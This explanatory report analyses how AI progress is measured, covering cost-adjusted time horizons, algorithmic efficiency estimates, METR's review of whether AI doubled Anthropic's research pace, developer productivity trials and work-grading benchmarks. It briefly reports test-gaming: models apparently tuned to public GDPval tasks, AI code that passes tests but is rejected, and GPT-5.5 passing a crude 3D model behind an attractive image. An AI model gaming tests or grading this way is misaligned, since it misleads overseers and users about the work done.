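There is a similar dispute over METR's time horizon. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* Ord divides the cost of a task at the limit of a model's ability by the time a person would need for it. Using a METR chart, he finds that each model's lowest hourly cost ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. At o3's full horizon of an hour and a half, the cost was $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, so he concludes that unsustainable spending produced part of METR's trend. He cautions that the chart covered few models, and that METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from o1's, which was probably too high.

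Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why the cost of running a model may rise. One is that the model is doing larger tasks, which also cost more when people do them. The other is that it is using more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task, and only this brings AI closer to being uneconomic.

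*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, a 2026 analysis of METR's task data, finds little sign that the gains came from higher spending. Models completed tasks near their 50% horizon for about 3% of the human cost, and that share did not rise from one model to the next. When the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of human labour, the horizon still doubled about every three months. The analysis also explains why Ord's costs were so high. Under his method, GPT-5 needs a budget of over $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its successes at tasks of that length cost a median of $1.29. Successes at much longer tasks help raise the horizon, so Ord was in effect dividing the price of a long task by the length of a shorter one.

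This is good evidence that AI did not become more expensive relative to people on METR's tasks, but it does not show how fast horizons would have grown on a fixed dollar budget. If an engineer costs $120 an hour, a cap of 1/32 of the human cost allows $3.75 for a one-hour task and $30 for an eight-hour one. The result is therefore compatible with the findings on GPQA-Diamond, where the questions stayed the same size and spending on each one rose. METR has since proposed an "expenditure horizon" that compares the costs of agents and people directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the early results, from a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, underwhelming.

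### Estimates of yearly efficiency gains

If analysts knew how fast methods improved, they could subtract that from total progress and attribute the rest to spending. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability, including a 2024 estimate by Ho and coauthors and a later one by Scher. For inference, Gundlach and colleagues provide their own figures, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an earlier set by Cottier and coauthors.

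| Estimate | What gets cheaper for a fixed result | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and coauthors, 2024 | Pretraining compute, 2012 to 2023 | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability score | About 6 times |
| Scher | Least training compute of any model at that level | 16 times |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Training compute, from a list of known innovations | 2.2 times |
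| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference on open models, after removing hardware gains | About 3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running a benchmark | 5 to 10 times |
| Cottier and coauthors | Price per token | 9 to 900 times |

Gundlach and colleagues report a larger fall in benchmark prices before adjustment than after, because the unadjusted figure also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers. Prices per token are especially misleading for reasoning models, which may cost less per token but use many more tokens. Scher's figure measures how soon someone can match an existing model with less compute, often by learning from that model's output. This kind of catching up can happen quickly even when the best models are improving slowly.

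Three well-known figures are similar. Ho and coauthors estimate about 3 times a year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has guessed about 4, and Gundlach and colleagues' adjusted figure is about 3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the similar training and inference figures as agreeing and pools them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* calls the match a coincidence. It argues that Ho's figure mostly reflects gains from old innovations at larger scales, Amodei's probably counts some hardware gains twice, and Gundlach's comes mainly from distillation.

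The second view is more convincing about the inference figure, because developers can reduce the compute needed for inference by using more in training. The pooled paper cites an estimate that training with 10 to 100 times as much compute can cut inference compute by about a factor of ten. If a company did this, an analyst who looked only at inference would conclude that its methods had improved, while one who looked only at training would conclude that it had wasted compute.

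An efficiency figure can combine many kinds of improvement. In one well-documented case, the cost of training a model to match GPT-2 fell 600-fold, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 seven years later. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuning and 8 from better data. This breakdown is a guess by someone who admits to having no experience training language models. If it is right, better data contributed the most, and companies now spend billions on data.

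Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all training, including reinforcement learning, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Public data on compute used after pretraining are too sparse to measure that part separately. The range is too wide to show whether methods improved faster after 2024 than before.

### The forecast that the fast period would end

In May 2025, Josh You predicted in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* that reinforcement learning compute would soon grow more slowly, which offered a way to separate this source of progress from the others. According to the article, OpenAI had increased this compute tenfold from o1 to o3 in only four months, a pace that would multiply it by a thousand in a year. The prediction was that it would reach the size of the largest training runs within perhaps a year, and then grow only as fast as training compute overall,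 about four times a year. Progress in reasoning models might slow down after that.

This reasoning depends on how little compute reinforcement learning used at first. When it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total training cost. Once the two use equal amounts, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, expecting perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase. In December, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) repeated that the exceptional growth of 2024 and 2025 "could soon slow down".

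Reinforcement learning took a larger share of compute. In July 2025 xAI presented a chart suggesting that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, was working mostly on reinforcement learning. That describes one supplier's business, not how developers divided their compute, which they have mostly kept private.

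The predicted slowdown had not appeared by the autumn of 2026. On the ECI, the frontier rose from 155 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 166 with GPT-6 Astra in September, or about 15 points a year, much the same pace as before. In its November update, METR put the doubling time for task length at 3.6 months, with no sign of a return to seven months. The prediction was wrong about the pace of released models in 2026, although You had said only that progress might slow.

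Its account of reinforcement learning could still be right. In the invented example above, cutting the growth of reinforcement learning compute from 100-fold a year to 4-fold lowered the yearly gain from 14 points to 9.8 under account A and 12.6 under account B. Over the nearly nine months from GPT-5.2 Pro to Astra, those rates would give gains of about 7 and 9 points. The observed gain was 11 points, but each new score is uncertain by about three points, so the data count somewhat against A and hardly at all against B.

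Other sources of progress may also have made up the difference. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains came from later training alone. OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining, so it can scale up pretraining again. Reinforcement learning methods have probably improved too, and AI systems now do part of the research. You's article also raised the possibility that better data and algorithms had driven most of the earlier progress in reasoning models, in which case slower growth in compute would matter less.

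## A case study: did progress at Anthropic double?

The scores of released models cannot show whether AI progress sped up in 2026, because companies use new models internally before releasing them and never release some. In the autumn, Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to data on its research, including scores for unreleased models. The results had practical consequences, because Anthropic's policy calls for stronger precautions once AI has doubled the pace of progress.

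### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

In Cotra's paraphrase, the July 2026 version of the policy sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect improvement in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI's research work, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, caused the speed-up.

Whether the first condition is met depends heavily on the baseline period. Suppose a company's index rises by 10 points in one year, 20 in the next and 32 in the third, and AI contributes little to research until the third year. Progress in the third year is 2.1 times as fast as the average of the first two, but only 1.6 times as fast as in the second year alone. If one year is long enough to count as "sustained", the policy requires using the second year as the baseline, and the company has not reached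 the threshold.

METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, which is an easier standard to beat if Anthropic's pace varied during that period. But coding agents arrived in 2025, so AI may already have been speeding up research towards the end of it. In that case, the rate without AI's help was lower than METR's baseline, and the true speed-up was larger than the measured one.

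Whether progress passes the threshold also depends on the scale used to measure it. If task length keeps doubling every four months, each year's gain in hours is eight times the last, so a company that measured progress in hours would pass the threshold every year without speeding up. The threshold is therefore a useful warning only on a scale where ordinary progress is linear.

Anthropic discusses this kind of risk in regular risk reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February edition and agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic cited a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating AI research before fully automating it.

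In the public version of the August edition, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the factor below two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". None of the available measures is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

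METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside its main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What METR could examine

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had invited METR while preparing to sell shares on the stock market. METR accepted no payment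 but did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. A planned check of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety was dropped partway through. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

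METR decided its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. According to METR, the company removed most of the evidence that had been most informative, saying its publication could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of how quickly methods improved, important intermediate measures, and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

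METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the matter for outsiders. They can examine the benchmark trend themselves but have to rely on METR's judgement about what caused it.

### The AECI estimate

The benchmark trend comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased models. Those models have no release date, but METR knew when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. In METR's main analysis, AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had during the baseline period. The baseline rate is an average over 19 months, not the pace in October 2025, so some news reports inaccurately described the result as twice the pace of a year earlier.

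METR also reported how far the result could move:

| Analysis | Speed-up | What the range or change reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 | Anthropic's models only |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | Uncertainty in each model's score |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | Mainly the assumed spread of task difficulty |
| All developers | 1.4 | Models from other companies included |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | Benchmarks plus other evidence, much of it removed |

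The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it leaves out the choice of models for the trend lines. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how difficulty varies among a benchmark's tasks, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

These assumptions matter because they determine the link function, the curve that converts ability into a score. Suppose a model solves every task that is easier than its ability and fails the rest. Its score is then the percentage of tasks below its ability, and we can work back to the ability only by assuming how difficulty is distributed. Take an invented benchmark on which scores rise from 50% to 70% in one year and to 88% in the next:

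| Assumed distribution of difficulty | First gain in ability | Second gain in ability | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 20 | 18 | 0.9 |
| Normal (bell curve) | 0.52 | 0.65 | 1.2 |
| Logistic | 0.85 | 1.15 | 1.4 |
| Cauchy (many extreme tasks) | 0.73 | 1.80 | 2.5 |

The units differ between rows, but the ratios are comparable. If a benchmark contains a few extremely hard tasks, solving the last of them takes a large gain in ability, so late progress looks fast. If difficulty is spread evenly, the same scores imply a slight slowdown. METR's data cover many benchmarks and so constrain the answer better than one test could, but they leave a similarly wide range.

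AECI has other weaknesses. Most available benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic released it, which made its score less certain. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how Anthropic used the index, adds that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker. Few models and tests linked the internal data to the public data. These problems are worst for the newest models, whose scores largely determine the recent rate.

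METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own trend may be the better guide. METR also warns that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

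### METR's judgement and the role of AI

Most of the METR team concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the baseline period. Their conclusion is based on more than AECI, so it could be more reliable than the index, but outsiders cannot tell how much the other evidence added.

METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it removed the details at Anthropic's request. Anthropic had earlier attributed the upward bend in AECI at Mythos Preview to human research. These accounts are compatible if people started the acceleration and AI later sustained it.

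The interviews provide some evidence for both causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try many more ideas. But two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, though readers cannot see what it was. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

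If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts this speedup at 1.7. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold therefore depends partly on whether AI has to account for the whole doubling or only most of it. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it.

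METR's conclusion surprised many forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues had put the chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 at less than 4%. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. The AECI trend alone is not enough reason to abandon those expectations, since its wider range extends down to 1.1. The case for revising them substantially depends more on trusting METR's reading of the hidden evidence.

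### A jump at Mythos or a lasting change

Even if the AECI scores are accurate, the recent trend could come from a one-time jump in level (a step change) rather than a lasting increase in the rate of improvement (a slope change). The obvious candidate for a jump is Anthropic's introduction of the Mythos models, which replaced Opus as its largest family.

A one-time jump can look like faster progress. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year but gains an extra 8 points halfway through one year, when the company introduces a larger kind of model. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year rises by 27 points a year, 1.8 times the old rate, even though the index rose at the old rate both before and after the jump.

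Models released after the jump help distinguish the two explanations. Six months later, a company that had returned to the old rate would have gained another 7.5 points, while one improving at 29 points a year would have gained 14.5. Forecasts differ even more, because the advantage from a jump stays the same size while the advantage from a higher rate keeps growing.

Mowshowitz considers a jump at Mythos with no other change a reasonable interpretation of the public models, but the public record has no scores from the months after Mythos. Newer unreleased models provide those scores, which count against this interpretation because they continue to rise along the steeper trend. Including recent internal models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic report, to 1.9.

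But ruling out a jump alone leaves open a jump combined with a smaller change in slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) used a Claude model to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. With a jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when the steeper line began ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give the model time to affect research. These estimates come from a published chart with large error bars, and their baseline runs up to Mythos instead of stopping in October 2025. Still, they suggest that a combined explanation fits well and makes the lasting acceleration smaller than METR's main estimate.

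The unreleased models also aren't all independent data points. Two of them share dates with released models and score within 1.7 points of them, and dprkay infers that each pair came from the same pretraining run. At 29 points a year, dprkay's figure for the recent trend, 1.7 points is about three weeks of progress.

METR's finding about training compute does not fully rule out a jump caused by larger models. A company's training compute can grow steadily even if it trains several models of similar size and then a much bigger one. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on Anthropic's usual compute trend while Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were well below it. In that case, Mythos could have gained from its size without any acceleration in compute.

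The rate of progress is ambiguous even within one model family. In one of dprkay's charts, recent models outside the Mythos family improved at 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line at 27 to 29. Those rates cannot both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. The smaller models may have been catching up by learning from Mythos's answers, which would produce a temporary burst of progress. dprkay tentatively concludes that Anthropic now improves about twice as fast as before, but that for much of 2026 it was closer to 1.5 times as fast.

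### Whether reasoning gains reached Anthropic late

A lasting change in slope need not come from AI doing research. After METR published its assessment, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have doubled their rate of progress once. OpenAI seems to have done so in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic in late 2025. The change at Anthropic is visible even in the public ECI.

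On this account, the 2024 break in the ECI trend came mostly from OpenAI. OpenAI's models set most of the records at the time, so its trend and the industry's were nearly the same. Anthropic was already improving slightly faster than OpenAI had been before OpenAI's break. When Anthropic's rate also doubled, it caught up and began to set the records. The two doublings happened at different companies, so the frontier's rate did not quadruple. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year or so later than at OpenAI.

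This explanation also roughly predicts METR's lower figure for all developers. Suppose the leading companies' rate doubled in September 2024, and Anthropic's doubled in October 2025. Call the old rate 1 and the new rate 2. METR's baseline period then includes about 6 months at the old industry rate and 13 at the new one, so the industry's baseline averages 1.7. The industry's later rate of 2 is 1.2 times that baseline, while Anthropic's later rate is twice its own baseline. METR found 1.4 for the industry and 1.9 for Anthropic. The industry figure could be slightly higher than predicted because Anthropic progressed faster once it took the lead, or because of noise.

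OpenAI's record supports nostalgebraist too. Its researchers also used coding agents heavily in 2026, so if agents can double a company's pace, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, but nostalgebraist sees only the break in 2024. However, the data are sparse and exclude OpenAI's unreleased models, which might show a more recent change.

The timing at Anthropic is harder to explain. OpenAI's scores jumped with its first reasoning models, but Anthropic's first model with extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in early 2025, months before the rate changed. The explanation works only if Anthropic's early reinforcement learning was too small or ineffective to make much difference, and the company fixed this later that year. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because if reinforcement learning starts as a small share of compute or takes compute from pretraining,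 it can grow very quickly while total training compute stays on trend.

METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up. That is a reason to doubt that late reasoning gains explain all of it, though it is hard to weigh without seeing the data. Those gains could easily have started the acceleration in late 2025, when METR itself thinks factors other than AI mattered.

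If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic has not met its threshold. The second condition would fail because research by AI did not cause the speed-up. The first would also fail, because the new pace would be the fastest sustained rate achieved without much help from AI, and Anthropic would have to double that. Future data could help test this explanation. Gains from a better training stage should level off as the company exhausts them, whereas research by increasingly capable AI systems could keep raising the rate, unless ideas become harder to find just as quickly.

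### From doubled progress to tenfold research labour

If AI doubled the rate of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps.

Her first assumption is that capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates on a logarithmic scale add:

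G = c + m.

G is the overall rate of progress, c is the contribution from growing training compute, and m is the contribution from better methods. If overall progress becomes r times as fast while training compute grows as before, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. Their new rate, m′, is therefore given by

m′/m = r + (r − 1)(c/m).

If compute and methods used to contribute equally to progress, methods must improve three times as fast for progress to double. If compute used to contribute half as much as methods, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it came from AI.

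Cotra next divides research into labour and experiments. She uses a Cobb–Douglas model, a standard economic formula for combining inputs, and assumes that the two inputs are about equally important. The rate at which methods improve is then proportional to √(L × E), where L is research labour and E is the compute available for experiments. If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling this rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

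Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas become harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute roughly offset this and kept progress steady. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but staff grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the required increase in labour may have reached about tenfold after several months, though she calls this figure very uncertain.

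The result changes a great deal if the true speed-up is 1.4, METR's figure for all developers:

| Step | Overall progress 2 times as fast | Overall progress 1.4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of improvement in methods | 2 to 3 times | 1.4 to 1.8 times |
| Labour needed at the start | 4 to 9 times | 2 to 3.2 times |
| Labour needed after several months | About 10 times | About 3 times |

The last figure in the right-hand column is roughly adapted from Cotra's. Her allowance for harder ideas raises the midpoint of the starting range, about 6, by two-thirds. A smaller speed-up uses up ideas more slowly, so the allowance should be smaller, perhaps a quarter. The required labour falls so sharply because the model magnifies the overall speed-up and then squares the result. The range of 1.3 to 3 in METR's judgement therefore becomes a much wider range for researchers' productivity.

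Cotra compares "ten times the labour" to researchers living through ten working days for each day that passes outside. This is different from having ten times as many people, who would duplicate work and need managing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a similar definition. A factor of four means that a company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had achieved even this.

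Other estimates of researchers' productivity lie on both sides of the threefold figure. Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate agrees with informal polls in which staff reported a factor of about twelve, though METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In a July METR note that some colleagues disputed, Kwa (2026) inferred from code output that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. A factor of two would make methods improve 1.4 times as fast and speed up overall progress by only 20% to 30%, assuming equal weights for labour and experiments and making no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

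The equal weights are another large source of uncertainty. If labour has a third of the weight and experiments have two-thirds, the starting requirement for doubled progress rises from 4–9 times to 8–27 times. If labour has two-thirds of the weight, it falls to 2.8–5.2 times. These weights are hard to determine from METR's findings. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling without faster growth in training compute counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. But such a doubling doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of compute would cap progress at several times today's pace.

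Davidson also says that if AI is not the main cause, and neither hiring nor experiment compute grew faster, then the same research effort must have produced more progress than before, perhaps because a promising new method gave researchers many easy improvements to find. That would be evidence about how much progress a given amount of research can produce, not about how much research AI can do.

Compute for experiments could change the result as much as any other assumption. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli argues that experiment compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. In Cotra's model, experiment compute and labour can replace each other. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its old trend implied, it would need half as much extra labour, and the starting range for doubled progress would fall to between 2 and 4.5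 times. If overall progress was also 1.4 times as fast, with methods improving 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, AI would initially have had to make researchers only about 30% to 60% more productive.

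## Trials and expert grading on real work

Cotra inferred how much AI helps researchers from how fast their company's models improved. One can also measure the help directly, by timing people at their own work or by having experts judge whether AI's work is good enough to use. Both kinds of study use work that somebody wanted done instead of test questions.

### METR's 2025 trial of software developers

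Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks (*Progress Report*, 2025). The developers picked tasks from their own to-do lists and split large projects into pieces that would take an hour or two. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. Random assignment should have made the two groups of tasks about equally hard.

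Jobs took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to a later summary by METR (2026). The developers nevertheless thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

The result describes the tools of early 2025, and a single trial cannot give a rate of progress. But the trial's baseline, a person working without AI, stays much the same whatever is improving the models, so a series of such trials could have shown how quickly AI's help was growing.

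Surveys are a cheaper way to get such a series, though the developers' mistake is a reason to distrust them. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. If people exaggerate by the same proportion every year, the ratio of 2 to 1.3 is still right. But they were recalling 2025 a year later, so they may have exaggerated that figure by a different proportion. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind.

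### Why the follow-up could not measure the change

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 jobs. With AI, jobs took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero effect.

AI made jobs take 19% longer in the first estimate and 18% less time in the later estimate for returning developers. Taken at face value, this means AI's effect on speed improved by a factor of about 1.45 (1.19/0.82) in roughly half a year. Even if the two estimates were independent and unbiased, the factor could be anywhere from 1.05 to 2. The first estimate also includes six developers who did not return. METR considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of the change, and Bowley warns against quoting the 18% as a productivity gain.

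The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more reluctant.

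Missing jobs can distort a rate of progress even more than a single result, because developers hold back more of them as AI improves. Take two invented trials in which each developer has ten jobs, all equally long without AI:

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs on which AI saves 10% of the time | 8 | 6 |
| Jobs on which AI saves 70% of the time | 2 | 4 |
| Average saving on all ten jobs | 22% | 34% |
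| 70% jobs that the developer submits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Average saving on the submitted jobs | 22% | 19% |

AI's help grew by half, but the experimenter would report that it had shrunk.

The trial's data suggest that this bias was present. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up across all jobs but 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the jobs they held back were more extreme examples of the same kind, the true average was higher than 6%. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and jobs, which would limit the bias, but that minority probably includes the heaviest users of AI.

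Timing developers also became harder. Those who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, so nobody could say exactly how long one job had taken. Some took on different kinds of work when they had AI, and AI does not really save time on a job they would never have done by hand. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this type of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much.

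### Comparing AI's work with a professional's

Grading finished work does not require people who will work without AI, because a professional has already done each job. Experts only have to judge whether the AI's version is as good.

OpenAI's GDPval makes such comparisons across 44 occupations. Epoch AI describes example tasks in which the model has to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment, compile a report on an insurance claim from two investigators' reports, or answer a question about a government savings plan. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train and test AI, publishes 2026 scores on the original public tasks and on an extension that it keeps private, so developers cannot train on it.

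| Model | Public tasks | Held-out tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 points |

Four of the models score within two points of one another on the public tasks, which suggests that those tasks are close to saturation. From Opus 4.8 to the later Fable 5, scores fall six points on the public tasks and rise six on the held-out ones. Some of the models may have been better prepared for the public tasks in particular, since Fable 5's score drops only half as much as the others' between the public and held-out tasks. The held-out tasks may be harder, but that alone would not obviously explain the difference.

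Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that GDPval, like most benchmarks, also leaves out what happens between tasks, such as meetings and building trust with clients.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), which has a clearer history, consists of 240 freelance projects, in fields from architecture to video animation, that were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported that the best agent at the launch in October 2025 met that standard on 2.5% of projects and the worst on 0.8%. Less than eight months later, Fable 5 met it on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's figure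 is 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

A sixfold increase is hard to explain as noise, but its size is uncertain because the two scores represent only about 6 and 38 of the 240 projects. If we treat the 240 as a random sample of freelance work, the true increase could be from about threefold to fifteenfold.

The Center also improved the newer models' working conditions. They ran in commercial coding tools that developers use, with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent criticised each draft, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the project reached its spending limit. The limit was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Even the higher limit was only a quarter of the average human price of $600. Nobody can tell how much of the increase came from better models unless someone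 reruns the 2025 models under these conditions. The change from Opus 4.8, at 8.3%, to Fable 5 is easier to interpret because their conditions were much the same apart from the spending limit.

Human judges are expensive, so the Center built an automated one. It set the judge's threshold to match human verdicts on earlier models, then tried it on two new ones:

| | Human judges | Automated judge |
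|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Between the earlier models and Opus 4.8, the success rate rose by a factor of 2.5 according to human graders and about six according to the automated judge. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so its grades could be used for a leaderboard but not to measure the rate of progress. It made errors partly because checking the work takes some of the same skills as doing it. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D file would have found the crude 3D model inside.

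The RLI results also limit how widely METR's time horizon applies. Models did not fail more often on projects that had taken people longer. Current models can fail to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet they take minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. Hours of human work may therefore measure difficulty reasonably well for programming but poorly for freelance work in general.

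### Code that a maintainer would accept

The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge each proposed change to its code. METR (2026) asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, and found that they would have rejected roughly half. The agents had no chance to revise their changes in response to comments, as a human contributor would, so the finding applies to first attempts.

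A constant rejection rate of one half would halve every gain without affecting comparisons of speed, but a changing rate would distort them. The tests understate recent progress if newer models write cleaner code, and overstate it if companies have mainly trained those models to pass tests. METR's study pools agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, so its overall rejection rate of one half is consistent with either case.

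FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is meant to measure acceptability directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours writing each task and its marking criteria. Some criteria, called blockers, identify faults that would make the maintainer refuse the change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and other solutions earn points for quality.

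In one task, Opus 4.8 had to add a function that prints all of a program's warnings. It used the function for only the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was correct, but if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, the warning would be split between two places. This is a blocker, although a test of the output alone would not catch it.

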